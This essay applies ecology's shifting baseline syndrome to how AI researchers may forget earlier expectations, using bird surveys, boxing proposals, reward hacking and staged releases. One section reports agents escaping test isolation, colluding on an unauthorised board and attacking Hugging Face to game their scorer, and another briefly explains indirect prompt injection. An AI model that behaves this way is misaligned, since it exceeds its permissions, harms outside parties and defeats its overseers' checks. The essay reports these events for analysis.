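# Personal and generational amnesia among AI researchers and developer staff

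## Two ways a profession can forget

In shifting baseline syndrome, people accept worse conditions as normal because they have forgotten better ones or never knew them. The baseline is the state they judge change against. The idea comes from ecology. People who live or work beside a shrinking fish stock or a dirty river often fail to notice how much has been lost. Ecologists distinguish two forms. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the earlier conditions come to believe that things were always as they are now. In generational amnesia, newcomers take the conditions they found on arrival as normal because nobody told them about the earlier ones.

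Either form could occur in AI, where the systems have changed a great deal within a single career and many of the people who build and study them arrived recently. But few studies have directly measured forgetting among these people, and most of the evidence on the two forms comes from outside AI.

### Children in Houston and scientists at sea

An early version of the idea appears in *Design With Nature* (1969), a manifesto in which the landscape architect Ian McHarg compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people lived in. Two papers from 1995 looked at how people judge the surroundings they know, one about children and the other about experts.

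Kahn and Friedman (1995), in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, interviewed 72 children in the first, third and fifth grades in a poor part of Houston, Texas. Most of the children judged it morally wrong to pollute a waterway in an imaginary case. *Environmental Amnesia* (Kahn, 2015) reports that two-thirds of them said they knew about air and water pollution, and could often explain both well, but only one-third thought that Houston had any. Houston is among the most polluted cities in the United States. Its refineries give off a smell on many days, and its bayous carry sewage. Kahn's explanation is that people recognise pollution by comparing a dirty place with a cleaner one, and these children had little experience of anywhere cleaner.

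That explanation came after the result, and the interviews do not establish it. All 72 children lived in one community, so their views of Houston could not be compared with those of children from a cleaner city. The children may also have learned about pollution in school as something that happens elsewhere. Kahn later interviewed children in other places, and *Children's Affiliations with Nature* (Kahn, 2002) drew on five such studies to present "environmental generational amnesia" as a problem in its own right.

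Fisheries scientists estimate the size of fish stocks and advise on catch limits. Daniel Pauly, himself a fisheries scientist, argued in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* that they tend to treat the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measure losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and the lower figure becomes the new normal. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes shrinks by 40% over each of three successive careers, falling to 600 tonnes, then 360, then 216. Each scientist correctly reports a 40% loss over their own career, but none reports that the stock has fallen by 78% overall.

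Pauly's answer is to take old testimony seriously. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, he complains that many fisheries scientists dismiss information about the past as anecdotal. They have some reason to, since old stories about catches can be badly wrong, and managers who trust them can misjudge a fishery. Most modern stock assessments account for historical fishing, either by including old catches or by estimating how depleted a stock already was when good data began.

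The Houston children and Pauly's scientists are both newcomers to a world already in decline. They fit what Sarah Papworth and colleagues, in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), call generational amnesia, a loss of knowledge that occurs because younger people are not aware of past conditions. The paper also defines personal amnesia, a loss that occurs because individuals forget their own experience. Someone with personal amnesia saw the full nets but would now say, sincerely, that the nets were never any fuller than they are today. Papworth and colleagues treated both forms as hypotheses to check in the field, since a person who reports no change may be correct.

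### Helen and Omar

Applying this distinction to AI requires two terms. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can use this ability to answer questions and write prose or software. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable models of the day.

Helen and Omar are hypothetical employees of such a company. Helen became an engineer in 2018, working on software that looked up answers in a database and returned nothing when it found none. A couple of years later, she saw a language model answer a plain question by inventing a book, including its author and publisher. She was shocked, and told her colleagues that nobody should sell a product that did this. She now sees invented references every week, and when asked about them, she says that models have always done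 it and that nobody ever much minded. Omar joined in 2024. Every language model he has used makes things up now and then, and he regards this as a normal side effect of the technology.

If a visitor asked whether anyone had once thought the behaviour unacceptable, Helen and Omar would both say no. Helen's answer would reflect personal amnesia, and Omar's generational amnesia. If Helen instead remembered her shock and could explain why it had passed, perhaps because newer models invent fewer references and her company now checks them, she would have changed her mind for a reason rather than forgotten.

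Helen and Omar fall on opposite sides of the end of 2022, a natural point to divide veterans, who were already in the field or company, from newcomers, who came later. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could talk to through a website, on 30 November 2022. It reached 100 million regular users in two months, which *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes as possibly the fastest growth of any web platform. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) dates the sustained urgency of warnings about AI from November 2022. Someone who took a first job in AI after ChatGPT's release had very probably already used a fluent chatbot, which was much less likely for someone who started in 2018. The dividing line is still a convention, and a later date would work better for a question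 about models that run commands on a computer without supervision.

Helen has forgotten that software used to return nothing when it had no answer, and that she once thought inventing an answer was unacceptable and said so. The first is a fact about what systems did, the second about what people expected of them or said they would do. Plenty of old software still runs, and so do some old models. Anyone can download GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and see how it behaves. But an old expectation survives only if someone wrote it down at the time, in a survey answer, an email or a company's published promise.

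A person can also remember what earlier models were like but forget what they expected at the time. An engineer might describe exactly how clumsy the models of 2019 were, but not remember what he said then that his company would do before it released a better model. Forgetting the expectation is more serious for someone judging whether a company has kept its word.

### Whom to ask

As long as Helen remembers, she can easily fill the gap in Omar's knowledge over lunch. Once she has forgotten, asking her does harm, because she will confirm in good faith that things were always this way, and Omar has good reason to believe a colleague with six more years in the job. Only something written at the time can then correct either of them.

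So an outsider who wants to know whether a company has forgotten its past needs to check the memories of its longest-serving staff against documents from the period. If the two match, the company's problem is teaching newer staff, which the veterans can do. If they don't match, everyone, including the veterans, needs the documents first. Workplaces will usually have some veterans who remember and others who contradict them, and the documents are needed to settle who is right.

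Kahn and Pauly disagree about how much records help. Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, argues that Pauly's version assumes that historical records and present knowledge can correct people's baselines. Kahn is less hopeful about environmental generational amnesia, because people form that baseline as young children, from the nature around them, and it goes too deep for a document to shift easily. Kahn grants that the research behind this view is still modest, though its findings agree across places and cultures. AI staff form their picture of a normal system as adults, at university or at work, which makes them much more like Pauly's fisheries scientists than like the children of Houston. That is a reason to expect records to work on them, but this inference from ecology would need to be tested on AI staff.

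### Where the comparison with ecology is loose

Fisheries science and AI also differ in how far apart their generations are. A generation of fisheries scientists lasts decades, and the oldest have retired by the time the youngest start work. In AI, cohorts (people who entered the field in the same period) are a few years apart and work together. This should make generational amnesia easier to prevent, because newcomers can still ask the people who remember. But a company that grows fast enough can end up with very few of those people per newcomer, even if none of them leave.

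The direction of change also differs, since fish stocks fell while AI systems have become more capable. Someone whose baseline is this year's models will underrate how far AI has come, and may underrate how soon the next change will arrive. The Irish writer Mark Henry calls the failure to notice slow improvement "progress attention deficit". The standards to which people hold AI systems and their makers can still fall, such as how much testing they expect before a release or which failures they will tolerate. Anyone who claims that AI researchers have forgotten something therefore has to specify what it is and whether it rose or fell.

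Standards can also rise. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word "safety" has widened in discussions of AI to cover less severe problems and new kinds of problem. If they are right, Omar may call something a safety failure that would not have concerned Helen in 2018. A shifting baseline is still possible, because a field can add new worries while it grows more tolerant of old ones. A general rise in concern is therefore weak evidence about whether any particular concern has faded.

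The earlier expectation may also have been wrong. The number of cod in a bay in 1900 is a fact, whether or not anyone remembers it. But an engineer's expectations of AI systems in 2018 were forecasts, and her views on what was acceptable were opinions, formed before anyone had much experience with such systems. Some of the alarm of those years may have been misplaced. Recovering an old expectation shows us what people thought, but leaves open whether they should think it again.

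There may also have been little to forget. Barkett and colleagues note that none of the frontier developers is much more than a decade old, and that when a technology has no mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. Pauly could assume that the sea once held more fish, but in AI the earlier norm may turn out to be a few people's conflicting opinions.

### Earlier attempts to apply the idea to AI

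Writers on AI have come closest through a related idea, the normalization of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed it to explain the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. For years, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and each safe return counted as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. Somebody would once have had to prove that flying was safe, but by the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe.

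Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied this to language models in a 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison (2025) quoted and recommended in a blog post of the same title. Rehberger worries that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, especially when an attacker is involved. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may follow them. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they become less careful or stop human review because "it worked last time". They mistake the lack of a successful attack for security. Willison had been wondering for some time whether anyone would care about such weaknesses before one caused serious economic damage.

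Barkett and colleagues make the longer case, which is, as far as they know, the first sustained application of Vaughan's idea to frontier AI. They compare AI companies with NASA before *Challenger*, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They find the same problems in all of them: pressure to produce, false comfort from past success, organisational structures that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and overseers who have lost their independence. They also argue that every generation of AI systems that developers deploy without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. This is very close to Pauly's claim, though they cite neither Pauly nor Kahn.

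Normalization of deviance and amnesia can reinforce each other, but they are different processes. NASA's engineers remembered the erosion and had documented it, but the organisation came to interpret it differently. A company whose staff remembered everything could drift in the same way. Amnesia plays a part when people who join after the drift learn the relaxed practice as normal, or when people who took part in the drift forget the standard they started with. Barkett and colleagues do not separate these two groups, and Rehberger's argument is more about companies' habits than their employees' memories.

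Roy-Stang and Davies discuss individual psychology more fully, reviewing some twenty human biases that could distort judgment about AI. Two of these are related to amnesia. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was, and normalcy bias leads people to expect things to carry on as usual despite signs of danger. The review does not include shifting baselines. Its evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments on topics other than AI, and for AI it proposes future studies.

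Evidence from inside AI companies is no stronger. Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have left frontier developers in public protest, and the developers have revised their safety policies several times. One would expect this if standards were slipping, but they write that one would expect much the same if the organisations were learning and adapting under difficult conditions.

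## How ecologists test for each form

Ecologists faced a similar problem when younger people described a poorer sea or forest than older people did. The young may never have heard about the better years, but the old may also be exaggerating them. According to Mongabay's *Researchers interview villagers in Yorkshire to prove the unreliability of people’s perception* (2009), the idea of shifting baselines had become established in conservation before anyone tested it scientifically. Papworth and colleagues (2009) worked out what researchers must show before they can attribute a difference in perception to amnesia, and how to tell which form it is.

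### Papworth's table

The paper sets two conditions. First, the environment must have changed, and researchers need evidence of the change from a source other than the people they interview. Second, people's perceptions, when compared with that evidence, must show the pattern for one form of amnesia. For either form, people must be right about the present. For generational amnesia, older or more experienced people must also be more accurate about the past. For personal amnesia, people must wrongly believe that the past was the same as the present.

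Papworth and colleagues sorted the possible results into a table. Suppose that researchers ask the residents of a village how many pairs of starlings it had 20 years ago and how many it has today. With invented numbers, the possibilities are:

| True number, then and now | What residents believe | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | Accurate static perception |
| 40 and 40 | 100 and 40 | Memory illusion |
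| 100 and 40 | Older residents: 100 and 40; younger residents: 40 and 40 | Generational amnesia |
| 100 and 40 | 40 and 40, even among people who lived there 20 years ago | Personal amnesia |
| 100 and 40 | 100 and 100 | Change blindness |

A resident who answers "40 and 40" may be right, may have arrived after the numbers changed, or may have forgotten the change. To find out which, researchers need a bird count from 20 years ago and the date the resident moved in.

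Memory illusion is the main reason to insist on independent evidence. If older residents recall 100 pairs that never existed, they will disagree with younger residents as they would in generational amnesia, but the younger ones will be right. Many studies cannot rule this out. *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Jones, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes two published tests of the idea, gives an example from the Gulf of California. The oldest fishermen there knew five times as many species as the youngest and reported declines at four times as many fishing sites. But the researchers did not compare these answers statistically with data on the fish, so the study mainly shows that the generations had different experiences.

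A resident with change blindness still pictures the village of 20 years ago and has not noticed that the starlings have gone. This person's memory of the past is sound and would help anyone trying to reconstruct it. Change blindness is easy to confuse with personal amnesia, because in both cases people report that nothing has changed. A study of people who manage the Dogger Bank, an area of the North Sea, took their unchanging perceptions as evidence of shifting baselines. Jones thinks change blindness is more likely, because the managers' answers did not vary with age or experience. This counts against generational amnesia, but personal amnesia can affect people of any age. Distinguishing it from change blindness would require checking whether the managers' picture matched the present sea or the past one.

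### Hunters in Africa and villagers in Yorkshire

Papworth and colleagues applied their conditions to three case studies of 17 hunters in Gabon, 47 hunters in Equatorial Guinea, and 50 residents of Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. Only the Yorkshire study met both conditions. Few hunted forests have animal counts that go back a working lifetime. Without such counts, researchers cannot tell whether a hunter who reports a decline is remembering or imagining it, or whether a hunter who reports no decline has forgotten one.

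In Yorkshire, the researchers had data on local birds. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), they asked each resident to name the three most common birds in the village in 2006 and the three most common 20 years earlier. The correct answers were wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006, and wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier period. Older residents were more accurate than younger ones about the earlier period, but both groups were equally accurate about 2006.

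The question about the present works as a control. If older people just knew more about birds, or had more time to watch them, they should have done better on both questions. Milner-Gulland, who co-wrote the paper, told Mongabay that the lack of any difference for 2006 suggests the generations differ specifically in their understanding of how the village's birds have changed. The older residents had seen the earlier birds and evidently had not told the younger ones much about them.

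The researchers also asked whether four familiar birds had become more or less common over the 20 years, and the answers supported the same conclusion. House sparrows and starlings had declined, while wood pigeons and blue tits had increased. Accuracy rose with age for every bird except the blue tit. Older residents were more accurate even about the wood pigeon, which had increased, so they were not just applying a general belief that everything used to be better.

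The evidence for personal amnesia comes from the 18 residents (36%) who named the same three birds for both periods. A resident who had forgotten the past would name the birds of 2006 twice, while one with change blindness would name the earlier birds twice. The 18 tended to name the birds of 2006, which suggests they had updated their memory of the past without realising it.

However, the wood pigeon and the starling belong on both lists, which differ only in whether the third bird is the blackbird or the feral pigeon. Someone who named the same three birds for both periods could therefore be right about all three for one period and two of the three for the other. Some residents may also have had no clear memory of the 1980s and guessed from what they could see in the garden, which would produce the same answer as sincerely believing that nothing had changed. The researchers found nothing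 that distinguished the residents who gave the same answer twice from their neighbours. The 36% is therefore better read as the share of people who might have personal amnesia than as the share who have it.

The study was also small and limited to one village. Jones adds that its bird data covered a short period, which made real differences harder to detect.

### Ten birds and 330 people

Jones ran a much larger test with Papworth and two other colleagues in the summer of 2018. In an online questionnaire, 330 people in southeast England looked at photographs of ten birds, including the wren, the house sparrow and the cuckoo. They ranked the ones they recognised from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year when they were 18. The British Trust for Ornithology has survey data on these birds from 1966 onwards, so the researchers could work out the true order in each person's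 county for both years. They scored how well each ranking matched the true order from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical), where 0 means no relation.

People's scores for the present did not vary significantly with age. Their scores for the year they were 18 were 0.007 higher for each extra year of age. On that estimate, a 60-year-old would score about 0.28 higher than a 20-year-old, despite thinking back 42 years instead of two. The researchers interpret this as generational amnesia.

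It is a slightly odd kind, because the residents of Cherry Burton all answered about the same past date, while the people in this survey answered about when they were 18. A 25-year-old who wrongly ranks the birds of 2011 is wrong about a time they lived through, perhaps because they paid less attention to birds at 18 than older people had at the same age. Jones similarly suggests that the generations may have had different amounts of contact with nature as children. The survey shows that younger people had a less accurate picture of the past, but it cannot show that older people failed to pass anything on. Older people were also no better at saying whether each bird had increased, declined or stayed the same since they were 18.

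Signs of personal amnesia were rare. Of the 199 people who had lived in the region both at 18 and in 2018, and whose local birds had changed in between, 37 put the birds in the same order for both dates. Only four of them (2% of the 199) matched the present order perfectly, which was the researchers' standard for personal amnesia. The figure in Yorkshire was 36%, but the two are not really comparable because this test was stricter. It excluded anyone who had forgotten the past but put two birds the wrong way round for the present. The four were all between 18 and 40, so they had less time to forget, and younger people in the survey had generally lived through less change.

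The researchers also tested whether people with a lower baseline ask for less conservation. Participants scored each bird from 0 to 5 for how much attention conservationists should give it. Older people gave higher scores to the house sparrow and the tree pipit, both of which have declined steeply. But age made no difference for the cuckoo, which has declined just as badly, and older people also gave higher scores to the blue tit and the goldfinch, which have become more common since the 1960s. Older people may be keener on protecting birds in general. So even where a survey finds that newcomers have a lower baseline, something else may explain their lower standards.

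### Seventy-three studies

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the fullest summary of the evidence. It covers 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how people of different ages, or with different amounts of experience, perceived the environment. The studies contained 77 measures, on subjects such as rainfall, fish stocks and water quality. Results were unclear or conflicting for 13 of them. Of the other 64, older people had the higher baseline in 55 and younger people in nine. If age made no difference, each group would be expected to have the higher baseline in about 32.

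This method, known as vote counting, gives a survey of a dozen people the same weight as a survey of a thousand, and a tiny difference the same weight as a huge one, whether or not it is statistically significant. Soga and Gaston used it because the studies differed too much in design to combine their numbers. The result shows that the difference usually runs in the direction Pauly would expect, but not how large it is. In the few studies that measured its size, the difference ranged from almost nothing to very large. In one Italian fishery, the youngest generation thought that over 80% fewer species had been depleted than the oldest generation did.

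The total may also be too high because fisheries scientists often set out specifically to find an age difference and may not have published studies that found none. Older people had the higher baseline in 22 of the 23 measures on the depletion of natural resources, most of which concerned fish, compared with 24 of the 31 on climate change, where researchers often had other aims.

A more serious weakness for a test of amnesia is that most of the studies lacked detailed evidence of past conditions at their sites, so they do not strictly meet Papworth's first condition. Soga and Gaston accept that some older people may have remembered changes that never happened. They doubt that this had much effect, since almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is reasonable for the overall direction of change, but it does not show that the older people in any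 particular study remembered correctly.

In many of the studies, researchers also asked people how much conditions had changed instead of what they considered normal. Someone who has fished for 40 years has usually seen more change than someone who has fished for five, so their answers can differ even if both are truthful. The younger fisher might know exactly what the older one saw and still report less change in their own time. To detect generational amnesia, researchers need to ask both about the same past date.

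All 73 studies questioned people at a single point in time, so none could track how a person's baseline changed. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who make a living from natural resources. Results were similar in the remaining groups, where older people held the higher baseline in 12 of 14 classifiable measures, but scientists and policymakers made up only a small part of the evidence.

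A more recent study, *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), asked people in two communities in northeastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with them. Answers did not differ significantly by age in either community. One possible reason is that older people there teach younger ones about the trees. Another is that the trees had not become much harder to find, since people often grow these species in their orchards. The study cannot rule this out because the researchers had satellite data on forest loss but no count of the trees themselves.

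### People who work with birds

Pauly's original worry was about professionals, and the evidence on them is much less favourable to it. In a study published in 2021, Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 site managers, wardens, ecologists, volunteers and others who manage, monitor or set targets for birds on reserves across England. The researchers compared pairs of more and less experienced people from the same reserve, which left 36 people in 18 pairs. On average, the more experienced member had first visited the reserve 26 years earlier, and the less experienced one seven years earlier.

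The interviews covered six birds whose numbers had changed a great deal. The nightingale, for example, had declined by 93% in England since 1967, while the buzzard had increased more than ninefold. For each bird, people said how many pairs they thought the reserve had now, how many it could hold if staff managed it entirely for that species, and how many it should aim for. If baselines had shifted, the more experienced people should have given higher maximum figures for the declining birds and lower ones for the increasing birds.

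Experience had no significant effect on any of the three figures for any of the six birds, or on whether the two members of a pair agreed about a bird's trend on their reserve. When people ranked the birds in order of priority, experience affected only the ranking of the nuthatch, which is becoming more common. More experienced people gave it a higher priority, perhaps because they remembered when it was scarcer.

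Two earlier studies that Jones cites also found no effect of experience among professionals. One surveyed 54 experts on Florida's coral reefs about coral cover, and measured their experience by the hours they had spent diving there. Only 17% said they relied on their own perceptions over other sources of data when making decisions. The other tested how accurately managers of protected areas judged the condition of their vegetation. About 60% judged it correctly, but the study tested only their knowledge of present conditions.

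A plausible explanation is that people in these professions keep and use data. A warden who arrived last year can look up national bird counts going back to the 1960s, read about past declines in books, and set targets with colleagues who remember more. Jones suggests all of these, and adds that people who choose this work pay unusual attention to birds. The study did not measure how often anyone consulted the data, so we cannot tell which of these factors mattered. One interviewee warned that local knowledge often goes unwritten: "Things that we think we will remember are never recorded". Three others said a lack of funding and paid jobs made it harder to pass knowledge on to younger people.

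The result is encouraging for any profession that keeps good records, but it applies only to what the records cover. A newcomer cannot learn from a 1970 count of nightingales what number wardens then thought acceptable. Written judgments can also have shifting baselines. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares written accounts of extreme weather over several centuries with natural evidence of the same events. The accounts differ from the natural evidence in ways that suggest people judged each extreme against similar recent ones. Someone who relies on such accounts will adopt their writers' baselines.

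The study of bird professionals had only 18 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real difference and cannot show that professionals are free of amnesia. Jones calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the maximum figures would require from 119 pairs for the buzzard to 850 for the blackcap, and England probably has only about 250 suitable pairs. The researchers conclude that any effect must be too small to matter much in practice. But the calculation holds only if the differences among these 18 pairs are typical. So few pairs cannot establish that, and the true differences could be larger.

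Another gap in the design is that the researchers compared the answers within each pair but did not check them against past counts from the reserve. Two wardens could therefore have agreed, as Helen and Omar did, because one had forgotten and the other had never known. The question about the maximum did not test memory either, since someone who knows the habitat can estimate how many birds it could hold without knowing how many it once held.

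Differences are also harder to detect among people with similar amounts of experience. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jones estimates that a sample with a narrow range of experience may need to be up to 45% larger to be as informative as one with a wider range. This would be a problem in AI, where cohorts are closely spaced.

### The test in steps

Papworth's conditions, with the improvements that the later studies suggest, amount to the following procedure.

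1. Choose one thing that may have changed, and two dates. Find evidence from both dates that does not depend on the memories of the people taking part, and use it to confirm that there was a real change.
2. Separate the people who were present at the earlier date from those who arrived later.
3. Ask everyone about the present. If one group is clearly more accurate, any difference in what they know about the past may only reflect how well informed they are in general.
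4. Ask everyone about the same earlier date, and compare their answers with the evidence. If the veterans are accurate and the newcomers describe the past as being like the present, the result fits generational amnesia.
5. Look separately at veterans who report no change. If they describe the present correctly and believe the past was the same, the result fits personal amnesia. If they describe the past correctly and believe it has continued, it fits change blindness.
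6. If veterans and newcomers agree about the past, check whether they are right. They may agree because the veterans have passed on what they know, or because the veterans have forgotten it.

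## Recovering what AI researchers used to expect

The first step requires independent evidence, which for an old expectation means a document from the time. An essay written in 2026 that looks back on the expectation doesn't count, however well informed its author, because it also relies on memory.

### What to write down

For each expectation:

1. Copy the exact wording, with its date and source.
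2. Name the holder, who may be one researcher, a group of co-authors or a company.
3. Note whether the holder was making a forecast, a proposal or a commitment, and any condition attached.
4. Decide what event would count against it.
5. Find out how many other people in the field agreed at the time.
6. Find out what happened, and whether present documents mention the earlier expectation.

Step 3 prevents the most mistakes. A forecast can turn out wrong, and a company can break or withdraw a commitment, but a proposal that nobody adopts has not failed in either way. Step 4 should come before step 6, because anyone who already knows the outcome will be tempted to choose an event that fits it.

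A few expectations were recorded with most of this detail, though older ones usually take more reconstruction. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former safety goals, still includes one set on 19 February 2026. The company wanted its own staff and tools to become at least as good at getting round its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders it pays to try. The entry gives a target date of 1 January 2027, the method for judging success and the company's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October.

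### Keeping advanced AI in a box

People who followed debates about AI in the early 2010s may recall a general expectation that researchers would study an advanced AI in a "box", cut off from the internet. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines in detail an "Oracle AI", which would do nothing in the world except answer questions. According to *Oracle AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, physical isolation was one of the precautions the paper reviewed. The paper also considers whether the oracle might manipulate its keepers.

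The proposal concerned a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, and the three authors thought that even such a narrow design raised considerable difficulties. Others were blunter in informal discussions, usually telling newcomers who suggested boxing that no box would hold something much cleverer than the people guarding it. As a group, these writers did not expect boxing to work, but many of them seem to have assumed that builders would at least try it. Papers by David Chalmers in 2010 and Roman Yampolskiy in 2012 also concentrated on whether containment was feasible.

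These writers were also a vocal minority, so quoting the boxing papers as what "AI researchers used to expect" misrepresents the field. Most AI researchers of the time worked on systems nowhere near superintelligence, and some of those systems, such as the programs that place advertisements on web pages, routinely ran online. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) remarked in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that public discussion of AI accidents had focused on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents, which some critics found too speculative.

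If a developer connected a superintelligent system to the internet without trying isolation first, that would count against the assumption. People disagree about whether any present system is superintelligent, so the assumption is hard to judge. Developers have plainly chosen to connect less capable systems. In a post about its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" in September 2023, but can now browse the web, run code and use computers. Even this short look back simplifies the history, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been searching the web since February 2023.

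The post describes what models used to do but doesn't mention the earlier idea of boxing them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures that developers will probably need against AI systems that might sabotage them, including monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can do, evidence about how they tend to behave, and human review of their code. The list does not include cutting the systems off from the internet. Developers still try to isolate models during some tests, and one such attempt failed badly in July 2026.

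### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, included it among five research problems about accidents. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it were rewarded for not seeing any mess.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could easily be summarised as treating reward hacking as a curiosity of toy systems. It said that research on the problem had been mostly theoretical, and that in the simple systems of 2016 the problem might not occur, or developers could correct it without much harm. Its real examples were small. Some programs had exploited glitches to win video games. A circuit designed by simulated evolution to keep time had instead worked as a radio, picking up signals from a nearby computer.

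"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) forecast that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". It predicted that an agent that had found an easy way to score highly would not be inclined to stop, and warned that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with whatever computes its score. If reward hacking had stayed rare over ten years of more complex agents, that would have been evidence against these predictions.

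In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, through a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models.

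Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these and wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the attack was unnecessary.

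The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Each record was so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from the data. Their account of the motive is an informed reading of what the agents under investigation wrote.

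The incident fits the forecast fairly well. Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about the rewards that shape an agent while it is learning, and these agents were taking a test, but in both cases the agent pursues the score at the expense of the task. A single incident cannot show that reward hacking has become more common, because that would require counts over several years.

Few people can have held this expectation in 2016, since the paper itself remarks on how little such problems had been studied. It later became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a "landmark", and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) re-examines three of its five problems against real cases. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, links to it as an example of early work on AI's risks in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The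 opening summary of the Hugging Face investigation does not mention the paper, but this is little evidence that it has been forgotten, because an incident report does not need a history of its subject.

One of the investigators also published a personal account called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone can remember a forecast and still be surprised by when, where or on what scale it comes true, so such surprise is not a sign of amnesia.

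### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose, and held back the full version. The company feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It released the smallest of four sizes immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

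OpenAI presented this as an experiment. It said it was not sure the decision was right and hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should publish their models. The documents therefore support two expectations, a fear about GPT-2 and a proposal that developers should release a risky model gradually while watching for misuse. Neither is a commitment to treat later models the same way. Opinion was divided at the time. Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected that it wanted publicity.

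The fear about GPT-2 itself looks too pessimistic in hindsight. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave a language model from 2018 , only slightly older than GPT-2, as an example of a system that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe and needed no special safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). But OpenAI had been worried about fake news and spam rather than catastrophes, so the comparison does not show that the worry was baseless.

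The proposal has lasted better. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The danger this time is unauthorised hacking. The delay is for six weeks, but Amodei said he could extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

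Amodei co-authored the GPT-2 paper. His November essay begins with his own history in AI, from joining the field in 2014 to the work on risks in 2016, but that opening doesn't mention GPT-2. A few autobiographical paragraphs have to leave most things out, so the omission is at most a reason to ask him about it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards than the one below. The company placed its models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could meet the requirements.

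Anthropic promised to pause only if its safeguards failed to keep up, so it might never have to. The summary "Anthropic promised to pause" leaves out this condition. Anthropic could also change the policy with its board's approval, and it said it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe.

The commitment still meant something, since Anthropic undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

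Anthropic has since published eight more versions, and they differ in when it would have to stop.

| Version | Effective date | Terms for pausing |
|---|---|---|
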